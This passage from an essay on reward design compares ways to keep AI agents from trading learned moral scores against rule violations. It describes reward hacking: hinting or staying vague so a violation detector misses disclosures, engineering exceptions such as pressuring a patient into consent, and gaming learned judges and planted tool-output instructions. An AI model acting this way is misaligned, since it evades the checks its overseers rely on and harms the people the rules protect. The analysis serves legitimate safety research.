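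In principle, an ensemble shouldn't treat this division of opinion as uncertainty. If 60 per cent of people prefer telling the father, well-trained models should all give that answer a lead of about 0.4 points. That small lead already reflects the disagreement, so subtracting more points would count it twice. But with limited data, divided judgments also make the models disagree more with each other. Coste and colleagues' models disagreed much more from the start when a quarter of the labels were flipped. In practice, an ensemble would probably mark down contested actions more than uncontroversial ones.

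The way developers record judgments adds to the problem. Hahami and colleagues note that standard training data gives a 51 per cent preference and a 99 per cent preference the same label, which records only which answer was preferred. If developers kept the actual split, a scoring model could learn that a case is contested even if the ensemble remained stable.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) estimates the scoring model's uncertainty and the inconsistency of human judgments separately, then gives a reward less weight when either is high. It reports 93.6 per cent fewer cases of exploitation in small grid worlds, and almost no safety violations even when up to 30 per cent of the human labels were noisy. Reducing the weight makes sense when human judgments are inconsistent because of careless mistakes, but if the inconsistency reflects a real difference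 in values, it pushes the agent towards whatever nobody objects to.

Worst-case scoring can go further and give the most critical community a veto. Suppose a designer trains one scoring model on each of two communities' judgments, and the models score telling the father at 6 and −2. The average is 2, but worst-case scoring uses the lower score, −2. Some designers may want a veto for serious or irreversible harms. They should choose it deliberately, because a designer who adopts worst-case scoring only to guard against unreliable models will introduce the veto by accident.

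### Marking down credit without discounting violations

A cautious designer should lower uncertain moral credit and raise uncertain estimates of harm. The designer can easily get this wrong by using the same code to subtract uncertainty from every learned number, including the violation detector's output.

Suppose an assistant hints at a patient's condition without stating it. The detector estimates a 0.6 probability of a violation, with an uncertainty of 0.3, and λ is 5. The unadjusted expected penalty is 3 points. If the designer subtracts the uncertainty, the probability becomes 0.3 and the penalty falls to 1.5. A hint that still gains 2 moral points after its own uncertainty markdown would then raise the total score by 0.5 instead of lowering it by 1. The agent could also learn to keep its disclosures vague, because increasing the detector's uncertainty would reduce the penalty.

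If the designer instead adds the uncertainty, the probability rises to 0.9 and the penalty to 4.5. With an ensemble, the equivalent is to use its lowest moral score and highest violation estimate. This makes the agent avoid some harmless answers that look suspicious, so the designer still needs a detector that is confident about ordinary cases.

Shrinking uncertain moral scores towards zero raises the negative ones. If a cruel remark scored −6, halving the score would change it to −3, so the agent would gain 3 points because the model's score was uncertain. Since the scale has no natural zero, another model might give the same remark a score of 4, and halving would then lower it by 2. Subtracting the uncertainty lowers the score in both cases.

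## What if the moral score counts only when the rules are kept?

An agent can't use moral points to make up for a broken rule if breaking the rule cancels those points. A designer can set the moral score to zero after a violation, compare options by violations first and use the score only to break ties, or let the learned model take points away but never add them. All of these designs depend on the violation detector, because a violation it misses doesn't cancel any points.

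### Multiplying the score by zero

A gate gives the learned score no weight when the detector finds a violation. The blended objective becomes

U = T + gM − λV

where g is 1 if the detector finds no violation and 0 if it finds one. In the patient-record example, the disclosure now loses its 10.6 moral points as well as the penalty of 5, so it totals −5 against the refusal's 5.2. More reassuring phrases can't help it, because zero times any score is zero.

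With the gate, a violation pays only if

T_break − T_keep − M_keep > λ

The rule-breaking answer's moral score no longer counts, so it doesn't need an upper limit. If rule-keeping answers never score below zero and a violation gains at most G points of task reward, any λ above G is enough.

Alcaraz raises two objections to a simpler version, which multiplies an agent's reward by zero after a violation. The first is that this raises a negative reward. Learned scores have no natural zero, so M could easily be negative. If the scoring model subtracted 11 from every answer, the refusal would score −5.8 and the disclosure −0.4. A gate without a penalty would raise the disclosure's score to 0, increasing its lead over the refusal from 5.4 to 5.8.

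His second objection is that two violations count no worse than one. An assistant that has disclosed a diagnosis receives no further penalty for disclosing the medication too. A multiplier between 0 and 1 would make the second violation count, but would still shrink negative rewards. Keeping the penalty λV outside the gate answers the second objection, and also the first if λ is large enough.

The designer must also decide how much of the moral score a violation cancels. If it cancels only the points from the step where it occurs, a disclosure that keeps the caller talking can still earn points on later turns. Cancelling the points for the whole episode prevents this, but also removes any credit for telling the patient and apologising.

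*AUDITPLAN* (2026) uses negative values for some failures instead of zero. Its model writes a plan identifying the threat in a prompt, then answers. A correct plan earns 2 points with a safe answer and loses 2 with an unsafe one. A wrong plan loses 0.5 with a safe answer but scores 0 with an unsafe one, so this part of the reward is higher for the unsafe answer when the plan is wrong. The full reward adds other terms, including one for safety, which may reverse that order. But those terms lie outside the gate, so gains on one can still make up for losses on another.

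### A gate on essential criteria

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a gate to train a model that answers questions about images. Their checklists mark each criterion as essential or additional, and the basic reward is a weighted sum. The gate sets the whole reward to zero if the answer

- scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or
- scores at least 0.5 but less than 1 on two or more essential criteria.

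The gate therefore stays open if a single essential criterion is partly met. A second gate sets the reward to zero for faults such as endless repetition.

If the car accident checklist had this gate and marked the warning signs as essential, an answer that omitted them would earn zero points instead of up to 223 of the 233. Rewards in this system are never negative, so the gate can't raise a reward by setting it to zero. But an answer that fails one essential criterion earns the same as one that fails them all.

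Before applying the gate, the system rescales each criterion's scores to run from 0 to 1 within the group of answers sampled for a question. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 1 become 0, 0.33 and 1, so the middle answer fails. If the lowest score had been 0.2, the middle answer would have received 0.5 and passed. Rescaling helps training tell similar answers apart, but it would be a strange way to enforce a privacy rule, since whether an answer discloses a record doesn't depend on what other answers disclose.

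The full system raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average on 15 visual benchmarks from 73.5 to between 77.7 and 78.2, depending on the training data. A reward that checked only final answers raised it to between 76.4 and 77.4. Besides the gate, the full system uses exact checks where possible, hides the correct values from the model that extracts answers, and has a specially trained judge. The comparison tests all of these together, so it doesn't show how much the gate contributes. It also measures correct answers, not how often a model makes up for an essential failure with lesser points.

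*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, describes a more direct test, though from only one project. An agent had been raising its reward for desirable behaviours while its answers got worse. This stopped when the developers gave those rewards only for correct answers. The account recommends adding this kind of gate instead of adjusting the weights, which fits the medical checklist experiments, where tripling the weight on critical criteria didn't help.

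A gate can also be too abrupt. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compares ways to reward shorter answers without making them worse. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, multiplying the quality reward by the brevity reward has the same effect as a gate. With continuous scores, hard gates made answers too short and lowered their quality, while multiplication shortened them without lowering their quality.

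If the detector outputs probabilities, a designer could likewise multiply M by the probability that the agent kept the rule. But this again lets a high moral score partly offset a violation. At a violation probability of 0.5, the disclosure keeps 5.3 moral points and the refusal has 5.2, so without a separate penalty the disclosure scores higher.

### Comparing violations before scores

Alcaraz's main design puts violations first and reward second. The agent estimates each action's total reward and expected number of violations separately, and discards any action whose expected violations exceed the lowest available number by more than a tolerance margin, δ. Even if the reward included a learned moral score, that score could not bring back a discarded action.

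He recommends not discounting future violations in tasks that end, so that a distant but unavoidable violation counts in full. A small tolerance δ also protects against errors in learning, because if δ were zero, an agent could reject a much better action over a meaningless difference of 0.001 expected violations. But the agent applies the tolerance separately to each decision, so small risks could add up. Ten decisions that each add 0.3 expected violations would add three in total.

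Alcaraz tested the design with a simulated taxi on a 10-by-10 grid. The taxi earns 100 points for delivering a passenger and loses up to a point per step. Rules forbid driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road, with some exceptions. After 2 million training steps, the taxi broke no rules and scored 77 out of a possible 79. It lost the other 2 points because it couldn't tell exactly when the morning would end, which affected where it could stop. On another map, a shortcut crossed one pavement tile. The strict agent didn't take it, but an agent allowed one violation did.

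These results show that an agent can learn to put rules first and still do its task well. Alcaraz compared only the strict and tolerant versions, so the results don't show whether this works better than a weighted sum or a gate. The taxi also had no learned moral score to exploit, and its detector had exact information about the relevant facts.

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) prioritizes avoiding violations over succeeding at the task when training language model agents that use tools, such as one for transferring money. Attackers plant instructions in the text that the tools return. A program compiled from a written policy checks each of the agent's actions. Training then teaches the model to prefer its own successful attempts without violations over attempts with one, so a violating attempt is never preferred, even if it succeeds.

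On new tasks, the share of attempts that broke a rule fell from 37.2 to 10.3 per cent, and successful attacks fell from 12.4 to 0.5 per cent. When the rejected examples were failures without violations, 31.9 per cent of attempts still broke a rule, so the improvement came mainly from learning which actions were violations. The same program counted violations in training and testing, but a separate test measured successful attacks. The model completed slightly more tasks overall, but in one run its success on travel tasks that required changing something fell from 64.3 per cent to zero.

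### Arranging for a rule not to apply

An agent can also satisfy the detector by creating the conditions for an exception. In a version of the taxi world without a time penalty before pickup, the taxi waited until evening, when a late taxi with a passenger was allowed to speed, and earned the maximum score without any violations.

An agent can keep to the letter of a rule while getting around its purpose, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. He compares it to people adopting dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns so that they could go outside. A hospital assistant that may disclose a record with the patient's consent could pester the patient into agreeing. The detector would correctly report no violation, so a gate would stay open and the disclosure would keep all its moral points.

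His remedy makes the agent consider its own part in creating the exception. The agent learns how likely each action is to stop a rule from applying, and counts as responsible if another available action would have made this less likely. It first minimises violations, then minimises actions that go against a rule it has switched off itself, and only then considers reward.

Alcaraz tested three versions on six small cases. In one, a tram may speed only when it is late, but it can make itself late by waiting for more passengers. An agent that only maximised reward behaved as intended in one case, while agents with the simplest remedy did so in four and those with the most elaborate did so in all six. The most elaborate version also recognises when an agent had a legitimate reason to create the exception, such as sharing energy with neighbours before buying more, but the designer must label the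 agent's goals. The cases contain no chance events and follow the same definitions as the remedies, so they show that the idea can work but not how often it would in practice.

### Using the learned model only to subtract

A third design uses the learned model to discourage bad actions and gives no credit for good ones. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* tested this in 2021 on 25 text adventure games. In human experts' walkthroughs of these games, 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned points were immoral.

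A small language model proposed actions, and the agent estimated the value of each one. A classifier trained on the ETHICS examples scored how immoral each action was. If the score passed a threshold, the method subtracted a fixed amount from the action's value. Otherwise it left the value unchanged, so the agent gained nothing extra from actions that seemed especially good.

The agents behaved less immorally throughout training and made about as much progress in the games as agents without the classifier. The researchers measured conduct using annotators' labels that the agents never trained on, so the improvement wasn't just a better score from the classifier. But game-playing agents of that period usually got stuck early and encountered few situations. Although the researchers started some games partway through to expose the agents to more, the agents were still too weak to test the classifier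 much.

In the hospital example, suppose the model deducts 4 points from any answer it judges immoral. The disclosure then earns nothing for its reassuring phrases. Its moral score can exceed the refusal's by at most 4 points, when the model judges only the refusal immoral. A rule-violation penalty larger than the sum of 4 and the largest task gain therefore prevents the offset, by the same reasoning as for a ceiling.

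With this design, however, the model can't help the agent choose between an acceptable answer and an excellent one. Like the gate and the strict ranking, the design also blocks genuine offsets. When the paramedic asks about allergies, the assistant refuses unless the designer has written an exception for emergencies into the detector.

### When the detector misses violations

Suppose the detector misses some disclosures at random and never wrongly flags a refusal. With a gate and no separate penalty, the disclosure's expected moral score is 10.6 times the share of misses. It beats the refusal once that share exceeds 5.2/10.6, or about 49 per cent. The table compares this with the other designs, assuming equal task rewards:

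| Design | Share of misses at which disclosure wins |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum with a penalty of 5 | Any, even zero |
| Gate alone | Above 49% |
| Gate with a penalty of 5 | Above 65% |
| Violations first, tolerance of 0.3 | 70% or more |
| Violations first, no tolerance | 100% |

A gate with an imperfect detector becomes less reliable as moral scores rise. If the detector misses 10 per cent of disclosures, a disclosure with a moral score above 52 earns more on average than the refusal under the gate alone, and one with a score above 97 does so even with the penalty. Strong optimisation might produce such scores, so a ceiling on the moral score is still useful.

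The agent compares violations first, so the ranking's limits don't depend on the moral score. But without a tolerance for small differences, tiny detector errors can determine the agent's choice. If the detector flags 2 per cent of refusals and 1 per cent of disclosures, the agent will disclose the record whatever the moral scores are.

It is also optimistic to assume that the detector misses violations at random. It might catch every plain disclosure and miss every hint. If hints are rare at first, the average miss rate could be only 5 per cent, but once an agent learns to hint instead of disclosing plainly, the detector would miss all of its violations.

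Yu, Wang and colleagues tested their judge on answers designed to cause errors. It wrongly gave credit in 18.0 per cent of checks on answers written to fool it and 11.5 per cent on answers that never stated a final result. Without exact checks, these rates rose to 21.2 and 15.1 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary answers stayed at about 95 per cent. A detector's accuracy on ordinary cases may therefore reveal little about how easily an agent could get past it.

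Exact rules also produce errors. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, the program flagged 71 successful attempts kept for one comparison, and in 26 of them it had refused a change that the user requested. It could also let an attacker's payment through if the recipient was already in the account's history.

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, nevertheless prefer exact rules, arguing that if a learned judge assesses compliance, the agent will game the judge instead. In their tests on computer administration tasks, penalties from a rule program cut harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt. Task success was about 10 per cent with the penalties and 12 per cent without, a difference well within the variation between runs.

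The agent's own model then served as the judge. In a customer-service task, it caught every violation, and 94 per cent of its flags were correct. But agents trained with it never completed the task and committed about 0.94 violations per attempt, compared with 0.38 under exact rules. In an airline task, the judge was better than written rules at predicting which attempts would fail, but training on its verdicts reduced the task reward to zero.

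The learned judge failed as a training signal in these experiments, but the results don't show that the agent learned to fool it. Li and Shi attribute the customer-service result to the judge's false alarms, since a frozen copy of the judge did equally badly. The judge was also a small model, and a stronger, separate one might do better. Even the exact rules gave uneven results, with an average success rate of 33 per cent that probably reflects one successful run out of three. Agents exploit other learned scores, so it is plausible that they will game a learned judge too, but the evidence for it here is indirect.

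### When every option breaks a rule

A gate can remove the training signal. GRPO, for example, gets no signal from a question if all the sampled answers earn zero. Suppose a gate covers the entire reward and a model breaks a rule in 90 per cent of its answers. Every answer will earn zero in 43 per cent of groups of eight. If the model breaks the rule in 99 per cent of its answers, this happens in 92 per cent of groups.

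*What Broke & Why* recommends training on good examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier tasks. Counting violations outside the gate also helps, because an answer with one violation then scores higher than an answer with three. Li and Shi found that, in a difficult file-handling task, 65 per cent of training updates taught the model nothing when it was rewarded only for complete success. Penalties and credits for individual steps reduced this share to 8 per cent.

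Penalties alone are not enough, because the easiest way to avoid errors is to attempt nothing. When Li and Shi trained a theorem-proving model only to avoid errors, its success fell to essentially zero in all three runs. Rewarding good steps also fails if the model never takes them. In another task, the model had to request access before writing to a protected file, but it never tried to request access under any of the rewards. After one demonstration, it succeeded on every new task.

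A gate can't use the moral score to choose between answers when all of them break a rule. Suppose the hospital assistant has a second rule, "give emergency crews the information they ask for". When the paramedic asks about allergies, disclosing breaks the privacy rule and refusing breaks the emergency rule. The gate sets both moral scores to zero, so the assistant ignores the danger to the patient and chooses by task reward. If the assistant instead compares the number of violations first, the answers tie at one each, and the moral score can then favour disclosure.

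Counting violations works less well when some are far more serious than others. Alcaraz suggests giving each rule a weight or ranking the rules by importance. With weights, enough minor violations can outweigh a serious one, whereas under a strict ranking the agent would break any number of lesser rules to avoid breaking the most important one.
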